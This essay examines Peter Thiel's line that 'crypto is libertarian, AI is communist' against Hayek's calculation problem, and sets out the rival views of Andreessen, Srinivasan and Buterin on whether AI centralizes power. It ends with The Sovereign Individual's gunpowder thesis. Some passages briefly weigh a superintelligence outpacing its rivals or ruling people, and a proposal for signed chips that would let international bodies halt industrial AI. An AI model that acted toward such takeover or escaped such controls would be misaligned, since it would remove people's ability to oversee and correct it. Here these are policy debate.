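# Peter Thiel's "crypto is libertarian, AI is communist" and the decentralist debate on AI

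## What Thiel said about crypto and AI, and why

The American investor Peter Thiel said "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist" on 31 January 2018, in a debate against LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The historian Niall Ferguson moderated. Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and had made the first outside investment in Facebook. Crypto here means cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and the shared records, called blockchains, that they run on. Libertarians want the state to have as little power over individuals as possible. Communism, as Thiel used the word, puts a whole economy and society under the direction of one party.

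According to Stanford's own report of the evening, Thiel made the remark after Ferguson asked what to do about authoritarian governments that use technology to clamp down on freedom. Thiel replied that forces of centralization and decentralization were at work in technology and even in politics. The technology site CTOvision gives a fuller version, in which Thiel first said, "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing," before he framed the same thought more ideologically in the famous line. CTOvision is an imprecise source (it credits Thiel with a remark that Stanford attributes to Hoffman), but the two accounts are compatible.

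Thiel's claim that crypto decentralizes and AI centralizes is easier to argue with than his line that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist. Centralizing means moving control over a resource or decision into fewer hands, and decentralizing means moving it into more, so anyone can test the claim once they know which resource or decision is meant and who controls it. Thiel was drawing on a tradition that Davidson and Rees-Mogg (1997) set out in *The Sovereign Individual*, which argues that technology decides how large and strong states can be. Others in that tradition have reached quite different conclusions about AI.

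### How blockchains and AI systems work

Ordinary electronic money depends on a record-keeper. When one person pays another by card, the payer's bank lowers the payer's balance, the recipient's bank raises the recipient's, and everybody accepts the banks' figures. The record-keeper can also refuse a payment, freeze an account or give the records to the police.

Bitcoin does the same job with thousands of computers that each hold a copy of the whole ledger. The payer signs a payment with a secret key and sends it to the network. The signature lets others verify that the payment came from the owner of the coins. Some of the computers, called miners, gather recent payments into a block and race to solve a numerical puzzle. They can solve it only by guessing over and over, which uses electricity. The winner adds the block to the chain and collects new coins. The other computers check that nobody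 has spent the same coin twice and then build on the new block.

Each block contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before it. Anyone who altered an old payment would break the chain of fingerprints from that point on. They would then have to redo the puzzle for every later block while the honest miners kept extending the real chain. A cheat needs more than half of the network's computing power to be sure of succeeding.

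Thiel described earlier digital money that lacked this design at COSM, a technology conference that O'Leary (2019), in *Tech Entrepreneur Peter Thiel Says Silicon Valley Is Losing Its Touch*, dates to 23–25 October 2019. In the transcript, Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel*, he recalls e-gold, a system of encrypted gold certificates with servers in Iceland, Dubai and elsewhere. It looked decentralized, but a single company in Florida ran it, and the authorities prosecuted the company and shut the system down. PayPal, which he had founded to free money from central banks, disappointed him for a different reason: after the attacks of September 2001, electronic payments made it easier for the state to follow the money.

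Modern AI systems learn from examples. A face-recognition program has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It guesses who is in a photograph, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. More, and more varied, examples usually make the program more accurate, so an organisation that can pool the records of a billion people has a large advantage over one with a few thousand. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained in much the same way on an enormous body of text. Training the most capable ones requires thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange results, usually inside a few very large data centres. Developers must pay for the chips and computing time, together called "compute", before the model earns any revenue, which limits who can train one.

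None of this requires a state to own the data or the chips. A finished model is a file, so the cost of training it doesn't determine who gets to use it.

### Thiel's reasoning

Thiel stated his conclusion at Stanford and gave most of his reasons over the next two years, beginning with a short history of predictions at COSM. In 1969, he said, people expected a few large computers to run everything. In 1999 they expected the internet to break up power. By 2019 the consensus had swung back to the 1969 view, with Google and "Google-like governments" controlling the world's information. He called AI communist "because it's centralized" and because the computer knows more about you than you know yourself. He was betting against that consensus, and thought the pendulum could swing back towards decentralization and privacy.

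About three weeks later, in his *2019 Wriston Lecture* in New York, Thiel (2019) grouped AI with "big data, centralized databases, surveillance", and an audience member asked him why it was communist. Thiel replied that AI was a buzzword that could mean almost anything, but that the applications people talked about in practice used large amounts of data to monitor people. He said that such knowledge, taken to its limit, might solve "Austrian Economics type problems", meaning the problems that Austrian school economists blamed for the failure of central planning. He also said that AI was "literally communist because China loves AI; it hates crypto".

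Thiel states his view most concisely in his preface, dated 6 January 2020, to a new edition of Davidson and Rees-Mogg's book. He describes AI and crypto as the two poles of a conflict over the future. He writes that AI "could theoretically make it possible to centrally control an entire economy", and he thinks it is no coincidence that AI is the Chinese Communist Party's favorite technology. He puts "strong cryptography" at the other pole, a broader category than crypto because it also protects messages and files unrelated to money.

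The argument is that AI needs large pools of data, that whoever holds them can watch people closely, and that with enough surveillance the holder might be able to plan an economy. The Chinese Communist Party, which wants to do both, has embraced the technology. This last point is the weakest support, because a government can like AI for its military uses or for economic growth, and Thiel himself has since qualified it. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) reproduces part of his August 2024 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, in which he suggested that the party might hold AI back for fear of losing control. He cited China's internet companies as a precedent. He guessed that they gave the party perhaps an 80% chance of more control and a 20% risk of less, and that the 20% may have been too high for the party to accept. He called all this speculative and said he did not fully believe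 it. Still, if AI might undermine the party, it is hard to describe as communist by nature.

Thiel had already softened the general claim a year earlier. In *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines*, an interview with the radio host Hewitt (2023), he conceded that technology is in some ways neutral and depends on its users, but maintained that a particular technology can lean one way. On this view, AI tends to centralize, but people could resist that tendency.

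### The calculation problem

The claim about planning is the most ambitious of the steps. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a state which owned every mine and factory would have no market in them and therefore no prices for them. Without prices, he argued, it could not tell whether a tonne of steel was worth more in a bridge or in a tractor. Economists call this obstacle to planning the calculation problem.

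Friedrich Hayek gave the argument its best-known form in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He argued that no planner ever starts out knowing what everyone wants, what every workshop can make and what resources exist. If one did, finding the best plan would be an exercise in logic. Those facts are scattered among millions of people, and many of them concern one time and place. A shipper, for example, knows which steamer is about to sail half empty. Prices let people act on facts they have never heard of. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, either because a mine has closed or because someone has found a new use for it. The users of tin do not need to know which. The price rises, so they use less and suppliers of substitutes make more.

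In its simplest form, the planner's task is to choose activity levels *x* that maximise *c·x*, subject to *Ax ≤ b*, where *c* is how much people value a unit of each activity, *A* is how much of each resource a unit of each activity uses, and *b* is the stock of resources. A computer can solve this, and the solution includes a "shadow price" for each resource, the gain from having one more unit of it. The Polish economist Oskar Lange concluded in 1967 that the computer had disposed of Hayek's objection. But more computing power only lets the planner solve a bigger version of the problem. Somebody still has to fill in *A*, *b* and *c*, which Hayek thought impossible.

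Thiel's version is better than Lange's because it rests on data. Tills, phones and sensors now record much that existed only in people's heads in 1945. Machine learning can also pick up skills that people struggle to put into words, such as recognising a face. This answers part of Hayek's argument, but it works least well for knowledge that people have yet to find. Hayek's shipper looks for half-empty steamers because he earns money by finding them, and a planner who abolishes that profit must give him another reason to look.

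Preferences raise a different difficulty. A system with years of purchase records may well predict what a shopper will buy next week. But those records come from people choosing between goods at given prices with limited money, so they show what each person was willing to give up. Many people do not know how much a shorter commute is worth to them until they have to choose a flat. Once the planner replaces the market, no new records of that kind arrive, and the model has to rely on records from an economy that no longer exists. There are also no records for products that do not exist yet.

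Planning also depends on honest reporting. Soviet factory managers had good reason to understate what their plants could produce, since a good year brought a higher target the next, and better software would not remove that incentive. Closer monitoring helps where output is easy to count, but much less with quality or effort. Defenders of planning rightly point out that large companies plan internally on a huge scale without markets between their departments. Those companies take their prices from outside markets, though, which a planner of the whole economy would not have. On balance, AI seems to reduce the problem of gathering knowledge and leave the problem of incentives roughly unchanged.

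When questioned, Thiel made a weaker claim than the preface suggests. On 17 January 2020, eleven days after the date on the preface, he spoke to the Mont Pelerin Society, the association of free-market thinkers that Hayek founded, in a conversation with Peter Robinson, a Hoover fellow. *China, Globalization, Capitalism, Silicon Valley, Political Correctness, and Exceptionalism* (Thiel and Robinson, 2020) records the conversation. Robinson quoted Hayek's verdict that a planner with all the necessary information is "a somewhat comic fiction" and asked whether AI would overturn it. Thiel said it was unclear and that people exaggerated AI somewhat. He could imagine a hybrid in which farmers sell their cabbages in the market while face-recognition software tracks everyone. At the Wriston Lecture, too, Thiel had said that AI might make communism work "maybe not so much as an economic theory" as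 a political one.

### What "communist" runs together

Thiel's slogan joins central planning, in which the state decides what people make and who gets it, with mass surveillance. A state that practices mass surveillance knows where people go and whom they meet, and can punish them for it. It can do this without planning the economy. Police don't need to know the right prices for goods to find a dissident, so Hayek's argument offers no protection against surveillance. Thiel's case is much stronger here, because software can cheaply monitor every camera in a large country, and no ministry could hire enough officers to do that.

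A third form of centralization is concentration in private firms. If a handful of companies own most of the compute and the best models, AI can fairly be called "centralizing", but "communist" doesn't fit well, because these companies have private owners, compete with each other, and may serve a government or fight it in court. Thiel blurs this difference when he speaks of Google and Google-like governments.

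The contrast between crypto and AI also looks less neat in specific terms. Bitcoin spreads control over a payments ledger among more people, but it does not limit camera surveillance or give anyone a data centre. A society could easily make full use of both technologies, with money that no bank can freeze and a state that monitors every face in the street.

### From the technology to its regulators

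Thiel's complaint about AI in December 2025 was about private firms. In The Spectator's *'I've been allergic to AI for a long time'* (2025), he said AI seemed "very concentrated on bigger companies", so a few of them might capture much of the return. He still wanted AI because he saw no other source of growth, and said "we would be out of our minds not to take it". He also said the meaning of "AI" had changed. A decade earlier it could mean machines far cleverer than people, or the "low-tech, big data machine learning" that he associated with China, and since 2022 it had meant language models. His 2018 line, with its stress on databases and monitoring, best fits the big-data AI of that time.

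In 2026 Thiel's target was the regulation of AI, whereas eight years earlier he had called AI itself communist. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that at the Aspen Ideas Festival that summer he accused Pope Leo XIV of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for rules on AI. In closed lectures in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October, he presented attempts to rein in AI as a path to centralized control and a "one world government", according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026), which draws on recordings that Politico obtained. The lectures are about the Antichrist. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in which this figure gains power by appealing to catastrophic risks and building harmonized regulation across the world.

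One can read all this as a consistent fear of the state. In 2019 Thiel worried that a party would use AI to control everyone, and in 2026 that an authority would control everyone to keep AI in check. In the Rogan interview, which came between the two, he said that "global compute governance", a proposal for international control over the computing power behind AI, "sounds even worse" than the frightening story about AI it was meant to prevent. He has a point about the mechanism, since a world body that decides who may train a large model would put that decision in fewer hands than it is in now.

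The other reading is that Thiel, who called AI itself totalitarian in 2019, now makes that charge against the people who want to restrain it. If AI does concentrate control by its nature, then leaving it alone leaves control with whoever owns the most data and compute, and rules might be one of the few ways to spread it out again. Many forms of regulation, such as an outside audit or an antitrust case against a single firm, also fall far short of a world government. Thiel doesn't address this in the reported Nashville remarks. His fear of one supreme political authority does seem constant from 2018 on, but his claim that AI leads there by itself, which was the interesting half of the slogan, has faded.

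Critics think the simpler explanation is money. Within weeks of the Wriston Lecture, Boing Boing (2019) mocked the co-founder of Palantir for being afraid of AI. The sociologists Gane and Burrows (2026) make the case at length in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*. They write that Thiel sympathizes with crypto, yet he backed OpenAI, built Palantir on AI and "profited enormously" from the technology he casts as the enemy. They cite Palantir's contract with Britain's National Health Service, initially worth £330 million, and a $30 million contract to build an AI platform for US immigration enforcement. They conclude that his distinction works "less as analysis than as provocation". Lichtenberg similarly observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses.

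This casts more doubt on Thiel's sincerity than on his claim. He can profit from AI and still describe it correctly, and an immigration agency buying an AI platform is a fair example of a state using AI to keep track of people. But the word "communist" fits this example poorly, since the state is American and the supplier is a private company with shareholders.

Thiel had offered a defence of sorts long before Gane and Burrows wrote. Asked at COSM about the power of the big technology companies, he disclosed that he sat on Facebook's board. According to the Mind Matters transcript, he then argued that the practical alternative to Silicon Valley was probably not "crypto anarchist decentralization" but Chinese companies controlled by the Communist Party, which would be even more centralized. That is a coherent reason for an opponent of central power to invest in AI, but in giving it Thiel gave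 up the choice he had offered at Stanford, because both remaining options are centralized.

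## Arguments from how AI is built and shared: Andreessen, Srinivasan and Buterin

Thiel ended up with a choice between Silicon Valley and the Chinese Communist Party. Three other technologists who share his fear of central power think there are more options. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), expects ordinary competition to make AI available to everyone. Balaji Srinivasan, a former a16z partner and former chief technology officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, thinks many rival AIs already limit one another's power. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, is closer to Thiel in thinking that AI tends to concentrate power, but he wants people to build other technologies that counteract this.

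### Selling AI to everyone

In "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay that a16z published in June 2023, Andreessen argues that the owner of a new technology earns most by selling it to the largest possible market, all eight billion people. He says competitors push the price down until nearly everyone can afford it, as happened with radio and mobile phones. He concludes that customers "capture most of the generated value" and that Marx was wrong to expect the owners to keep it.

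Andreessen says this works only if the companies have to compete, and he warns of a cartel. He borrows an old story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his version, people frightened of AI campaign for regulation, and established companies use it to shut out competitors. As a precedent, he cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to deal with "too big to fail" banks but, he says, left them much larger.

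Andreessen's safeguard is open-source AI, a term he uses loosely to include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. At the end of his essay, he proposes letting large companies and start-ups build as fast as they can, denying the large ones a government-protected cartel, and putting no regulatory barriers in the way of open source. He thinks governments couldn't stop people from copying open-source AI without monitoring every computer. In 2024 he also defended open source on national security grounds in *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler.

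But many people can use a technology that few people control. Billions of people use search engines, and a handful of companies decide which results appear at the top. Andreessen's favourite example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and worked down to cheaper models. Unlike a car buyer, though, a chatbot subscriber sends requests to a company's data centre, and the company can change the model, keep a record of the conversation or close the account. Andreessen predicts that AI will be "the control layer for everything in the world" and uses this to warn against letting activists and officials decide what AI may say, but it is just as good a reason to worry about the companies that own AI.

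The sales argument also gets weaker as AI gets more capable. A car maker has little use for a million cars, but the owner of an AI that runs businesses better than people do might earn more by using it to run businesses than by selling it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin in 2024 for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar point about power. He expected a major technology company or a government to build the first vastly superhuman AI, and saw no reason for either to share it with everybody.

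Andreessen's best reply is that customers who dislike a provider's terms can leave and run a downloaded open model instead. The threat of leaving improves the terms even for customers who stay, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. However, someone has to pay to train each new model, and that sponsor can stop publishing at any time, so open models protect users only while some rich sponsor has a reason to give a good one away.

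Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God*, which discusses an open letter on open-source models, points out that the companies signing it gain from competition among model makers, because competition makes it harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to form a duopoly. Andreessen has a similar interest. He ends his essay by saying that his firm is thrilled to back AI engineers, and the firm manages over $90 billion, according to the interviewer Harry Stebbings in a transcript on Versolexis. Start-ups and their investors gain from cheap models and light regulation. That is a reason for caution about his account of regulation, which relies heavily on one banking law, but it doesn't affect the point that people with a copy of a model can leave.

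### Many models, and people to check them

Andreessen's argument about sellers would apply to most products. Srinivasan, in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, argues from what AI models are like. The essay is undated, but it links to a podcast about the same ideas, a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (28 July 2025).

Srinivasan sees "polytheistic" AI, with many strong models of similar ability from many groups, rather than "monotheistic" AI, a single all-powerful model. He therefore expects a balance of power among groups of people working with AIs. He adds that AI is "arguably having a decentralizing effect", because there are so many AI companies, small teams can do more, and good open models keep arriving. He says the killer AI to worry about is the military drone, which every country is pursuing.

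He also says that AI works "middle-to-middle". A person has to write the prompt at the start and check the result at the end, so AI amplifies people's intelligence and does not act independently of them. Finally, he thinks AI cannot solve some problems, including the equations behind cryptography.

Most of these premises describe AI in 2025. Srinivasan describes the similar abilities, the number of companies and the need for human checking as true "right now" or of "today's AI", and he concedes that someone may overcome the limits. Only the mathematical limits, which he calls provable, could be permanent.

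The premise about checking matters more to the balance of power than Srinivasan acknowledges. As long as AI needs many people to direct it, a ruler or an employer needs their cooperation, and they can refuse. This premise has also become dated faster than his others. By late 2026 coding agents could work for hours, run their own tests and fix what failed. Checking code this way takes little work because a program either passes a test or it doesn't. Checking remains laborious where somebody has to judge the result, as with a legal strategy or a news report, and Srinivasan was still making this point in a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026).

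His premise about small teams has a simpler problem. If a team of five rents a model to do the work of fifty, it produces far more but comes to depend on the model's owner.

Srinivasan is right that AI "can't fake onchain balances" in the sense that matters for payments. A payment requires the owner's secret key, which a convincing fake video of the owner can't replace. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try them all. But "provably" is too strong, because an attacker may find a shortcut. Cryptographers trust most of their systems because long effort has turned up no fast way to break them, not because anyone has proved that no fast way exists. People are now using AI to help look for one.

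Cryptography limits AI only in some situations, even if it remains unbroken. A signature shows that the holder of a key approved a message, but not that the message is true, and an AI that tricks someone into signing doesn't need to break the cryptography. In a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2026), Srinivasan discusses cryptography and on-chain data as ways to rebuild trust online. These tools are suited to establishing who published what, and when.

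Srinivasan's other mathematical limit, on predicting chaotic systems, is firmer. In weather, for example, small measurement errors grow roughly exponentially, so each extra day of forecast requires much more precise data. A central planner with a powerful AI would face this limit too.

### Whether rival AIs stay level

The idea of polytheistic AI was already circulating in November 2023, when Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, doubted that a balance among many AIs would last. He had spent years trying to maintain a similar balance within Ethereum. The computers that approve Ethereum's transactions can run any of several programs from different teams. If most of them ran the same program, a single bug could disrupt the whole network. One program, Prysm, had a share above 70%, and it took a deliberate campaign to bring this below 45%. Buterin's lesson is that this happened because people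 saw the problem and coordinated to fix it, not because the market did so automatically.

Ethereum was also an easy case because the programs did the same job, so operators gave up little by switching. A company that chooses a weaker AI for the sake of balance may lose business to competitors that don't.

Buterin gave a more general reason in the 80,000 Hours interview. If all AIs improve exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. If growth is faster than exponential, perhaps because better AIs do better AI research, the ratio increases. A simple model of the difference has an AI's ability *x* grow at the rate *dx/dt = kxᵖ*, where *k* is a constant and *p* measures how strongly ability feeds back into growth.

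With *p* = 1, growth is exponential and a 10% lead stays a 10% lead. With *p* below 1, the ratio shrinks and the follower gradually catches up. With *p* = 2 and *k* = 1, if the follower starts at 1 and the leader at 1.1, the leader is 22% ahead at time 0.5, 83% ahead at 0.8, and eleven times as capable at 0.9. The two AIs look fairly level for the first half of that run, so we can't tell from similar abilities in 2025 which case we are in.

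In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) thinks many AIs are more likely than one. He expects sublinear returns to intelligence, roughly a *p* below 1 in this model, and adds that hardware has physical limits and that competitors are close together. According to a reader's summary in the newsletter Uncharted Territories, Srinivasan's earlier view was that the physical world has enough friction to stop the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, from taking over before others appear. These are reasonable grounds for expecting several AIs, but they are weaker against Buterin's worst case, in which one developer suddenly finds something worth a hundredfold increase in compute. Rivals would then have to copy it before the leader could use it to find the next improvement.

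Even a stable balance among competing AIs would not satisfy Buterin. He thinks that if all the AIs are far more capable than people, people become their pets.

### Defence without a central protector

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that Thiel's line about AI and crypto is a catchphrase but that "there's really something to it". His own reason is that AI lets a few people do work that used to require many. In 2023 OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that similar technology would let an elite of 500 control a country by force. He described how the Russian authorities allow a protest, identify the participants with cameras and face recognition, and arrest them days or weeks later. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and robot armies would remove that check.

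Buterin's answer is d/acc, a variation on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, whose followers want technology to advance as fast as possible. The "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy or "differential", which means that people should speed up some technologies more than others. Buterin wants to favour technologies that make protection easier relative to attack. People who can easily protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector, who might turn on them.

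Buterin sorts defence into four kinds. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when long supply chains fail. Biological defence covers vaccines and clean air. Cyber defence covers attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as theft from a crypto wallet. Its tools include blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs, which can let someone prove they are a citizen of a country without revealing their identity, for example. Information defence covers disputes over who is in the wrong. His example is Community Notes on Twitter, which favours corrections that users across the political spectrum approve.

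Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines an outbreak in 2042 to show how this would work. Buildings already filter their air, pocket testers detect the virus, and about 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak dies away without anyone being forced to do anything.

Two measures can stop an outbreak that neither would stop alone, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve this to 1.5. The outbreak still grows. If there are no filters, but 60% of infected people take precautions and infect nobody, each case leads to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new ones, and the outbreak also grows. With both measures, the figure is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 and the disease dies out, so a government that would otherwise have closed schools and tracked people's movements doesn't need to.

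A landlord who pays for air filters also protects visitors who pay nothing, so landlords will tend to buy too few. Buterin has spent years designing ways to fund such public goods without a central planner. Balvi, an organisation that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, has funded air filtering and open-source vaccines. Defensive technology isn't always decentralized. Buterin praises the satellite network Starlink for keeping Ukraine connected during the war, but one company controls it and can decide where it works.

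### A brake on compute

Critics in the AI safety community replied that this was fine if the world had fifty years. But they argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might be only three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. In that case, somebody would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his essay, and in January 2025 he proposed two responses.

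One is legal liability. He would hold users liable first, because they decide what an AI does, and then the companies that deploy and develop it, because a private user may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over, for instance by hacking, which would give every laboratory a reason to secure its machines. Liability suits a decentralist fairly well, since nobody needs a central agency's permission in advance. But it could be hard on small operators, and Buterin warns against using it everywhere.

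If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would need new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, and would stop if any signature was missing. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not switch off one country's data centres and leave another's running. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

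The power to halt industrial AI is extremely centralized under this arrangement. All three bodies must sign, so any one of them could stop every large data centre in the world by not signing. Thiel's objection to "global compute governance" applies here.

Buterin would not let the bodies use that power to decide which companies may train models or what a model may say. A licensing agency could make those decisions, which gives it many more ways to show favouritism. In 2023 Buterin had also criticised proposals for a multinational consortium that would build AGI itself, because the consortium could turn into a small world government. He ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolize it, and the majority chose delay every time. The samples were small and drawn from people who follow such polls, but the results fit his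 view that people accept a restriction on everyone more easily than a privilege for some.

I would expect trouble in two places.

A body that can switch off the world's data centres can demand something in return for its signature. The all-or-nothing rule makes the threat bigger, because a shutdown would also harm hospitals and banks that rely on AI. A state could also secretly build AI hardware without the secure chip. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, so inspectors would need access to military sites, which are the hardest to inspect.

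He calls both measures "temporary stopgaps", because he expects a laptop to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. The brake would therefore lose its effect eventually as computing gets cheaper, but nothing in the design makes the three bodies give it up sooner. It can fit a decentralist programme as an emergency power, with the usual risk that its holders will find reasons to keep it.

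The best-known advocate of e/acc, Guillaume Verdon, runs the computing company Extropic and writes online as "Beff Jezos". He debated Buterin in a podcast episode that Andreessen's firm, a16z, reposted on 9 April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* The notes to the original episode, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, contrast e/acc's call for the fastest possible progress with Buterin's wish to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. The two men also discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration, which must be possible for d/acc to work.

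### Whether AI works against d/acc

Some of Buterin's readers worry that AI itself favours attackers and large organisations, and that efforts to counter this may not be enough. For example, an AI can learn to manipulate people from a clear signal, whether they took the intended action. But an AI that protects people from manipulation has to distinguish tricks from good arguments that rightly change someone's mind, and developers have no comparable score to train it on.

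The worry is that AI could work against decentralization by making very large organisations more efficient. Large organisations waste effort because their members want different things and don't share all they know. Copies of one AI might have these problems much less, so a company or state that relied on them could keep growing well past the size at which human organisations become inefficient. They might even help with the incentive problem in central planning, since an AI factory manager wouldn't need to lie about what the factory can produce.

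Buterin's answers in the 80,000 Hours interview deal with only part of this. He would exempt AI that runs on consumer hardware from regulation, so that people keep private tools that no company can alter or withdraw. He liked the British government's approach of building up expertise first so that it could act sensibly at a critical moment. He also accepted that any delay only gives people more time. He wanted to use that time to develop tools that people steer step by step, then brain-computer interfaces, and eventually to make people themselves superintelligent.

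Wiblin thought this last hope was mistaken. He said that adding a person to a superhuman AI would be like building an aeroplane around a bird. Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, is not easy to specify, and that developers already build AI "around a bird" when they train it on human writing. He admitted that competition might still eliminate the human part.

The exemption for local AI protects privacy and gives people a fallback. It does little to offset the advantage of scale, because running a model on a laptop doesn't prevent a data centre from running a million copies of a better one. This is the objection to which d/acc has the weakest answer, and it is close to what Thiel had in mind in 2018.

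| | Does AI centralize by nature? | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Yes, in his statements of 2018–2020; he has stressed it less since | One party or world authority that controls everyone | Strong cryptography; no global control of AI |
| Andreessen | No, if sellers have to compete | A cartel that regulation protects; Chinese dominance | Free competition, unrestricted open source, and a race to stay ahead of China |
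| Srinivasan | No; he sees many rivals with similar abilities | Military drones, and fakes that people can't detect | Many competing models; cryptography to prove what is real |
| Buterin | It tends to, unless people deliberately build against it | Permanent rule by a few people, or by AI itself | d/acc and liability; as a last resort, a temporary cut in compute |

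## Arguments from history: gunpowder, the microprocessor and the nation-state

Thiel, Andreessen, Srinivasan and Buterin all appeal to history as well as to how AI works. The most ambitious historical argument in their tradition comes from *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson, an American anti-tax activist who sold investment newsletters, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of The Times of London. They predicted that the microprocessor would destroy the nation-state, much as gunpowder had ended the medieval order.

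### How weapons set the size of states

Davidson and Rees-Mogg begin by observing that people resort to violence because they often gain from it. How much they gain depends on topography, climate, microbes and technology, physical conditions that Davidson and Rees-Mogg call "megapolitics". They think technology has mattered most in modern times. The "returns to violence" are what a group gains by using or threatening force, minus the resources it spends doing so. Large governments absorb small ones if these returns keep rising as the group gets larger, but power fragments if a small group can hold off a large one with few resources.

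On their account, medieval power was fragmented because one armoured knight could overcome dozens of peasants, and a lord with some knights could resist his king. Wars were small enough for a poor district to pay for. Guns shifted the advantage to monarchs who could tax rich merchants, because a commoner could fire a gun with little training but buying guns in quantity was expensive. These monarchs could recruit common soldiers directly instead of negotiating with each lord for his knights, and no single soldier was strong enough to bargain.

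Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected the microprocessor to reverse this. Encryption would hide payments from tax collectors. Wealth held as information would have no location where soldiers could seize it. People who could work anywhere with a computer and a satellite link would move to wherever taxes were lowest, and governments would have to compete for residents as shops compete for customers. Small groups could also fight large ones, using "cybersoldiers" who attack computers.

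In a simple model, cheaper defence lowers the minimum population a state needs, while hidden wealth raises it. Suppose a ruler needs an army that costs *F* a year however large the territory is, and can collect *t* a year from each inhabitant. The state can pay for itself only if it has at least *F/t* inhabitants. If the army costs $10 million and each person pays $2, that is 5 million people. If guns raise the cost of the army to $40 million, the minimum becomes 20 million and smaller states fail. If encryption then halves what the ruler can collect, to $1 each, the minimum rises to 40 million.

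Hiding wealth from the tax collector would, by itself, make small states less viable. They gain only if their defence costs fall by a larger proportion than their revenue. Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought defence was getting cheaper, but their cybersoldiers were a guess about the future.

### What historians make of the gunpowder argument

Historians have argued about this since 1955, when Michael Roberts gave a lecture on what he called the "military revolution". He argued that the infantry tactics of 1560–1660 needed larger and better-drilled armies, which needed heavier taxes and more officials. Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) put more weight on fortresses. Cannon could break the tall, thin walls of medieval castles, so Italian engineers designed low, thick walls with angled bastions. An attacker then needed a huge army and many months to starve out a single town, and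 few rulers could afford that. Japan also fits the argument. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, when rival lords were at war, and about sixty years later the country was under one ruler.

Parker's fortresses support the link between guns and expensive war, but they don't fit another part of the theory. Davidson and Rees-Mogg hold that states merge when attacking gets easier and break up when defending gets easier. The new fortresses favoured the defender, but states grew anyway because only a rich ruler could build and garrison them. The cost of defence seems to have mattered more than its strength. Defensive technology that only large organisations can afford, such as Starlink, poses the same problem for d/acc.

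Jeremy Black, another military historian, doubts the direction of causation. He argues that much of the growth in armies came after 1660, and that governments had already become strong enough to make it possible. Germany is also a problem for the theory, because it remained a patchwork of hundreds of territories until Napoleon's time, three centuries after cannon had become decisive in sieges. China had a large unified state long before it had gunpowder.

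Guns probably helped rulers who could already raise a lot of money, a much smaller effect than ending the medieval order. Historians explaining that change also have to consider the Black Death, the growth of trade and the Reformation. Davidson and Rees-Mogg concede that the full logic of gunpowder did not appear until centuries later, in the citizen armies of the French Revolution. If the theory allows a delay that long, almost any later growth of the state will seem to confirm it.

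### The tax forecast

Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that "taxing capacity" would fall by 50–70%, but gave no date for the fall. They expected an untaxed online economy to cause it, and wrote that by 2025 this "cybereconomy" would have many millions of participants, some of them worth over $10 billion, and no taxes or government.

They were right about the millions of people and the fortunes. But governments tax online businesses and the people who work for them, and overall tax revenue hasn't fallen. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), taxes in its 38 member countries, most of them rich, averaged 34.1% of GDP in 2024, the highest figure on record. The average also reached a record in 1999, at 33.0%, so it can't have been higher than that in 1997. A state that takes 34% of GDP would take only 17% if its capacity halved, and about 10% if it fell by 70%.

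The forecast fits the United States a little better. Federal, state and local governments together took in 29.1% of GDP in 1997, according to govinfo's *Historical Tables*. The OECD, which defines taxes somewhat differently, puts the figure at 28.3% for 2000 and 25.6% for 2024, a fall of about a tenth.

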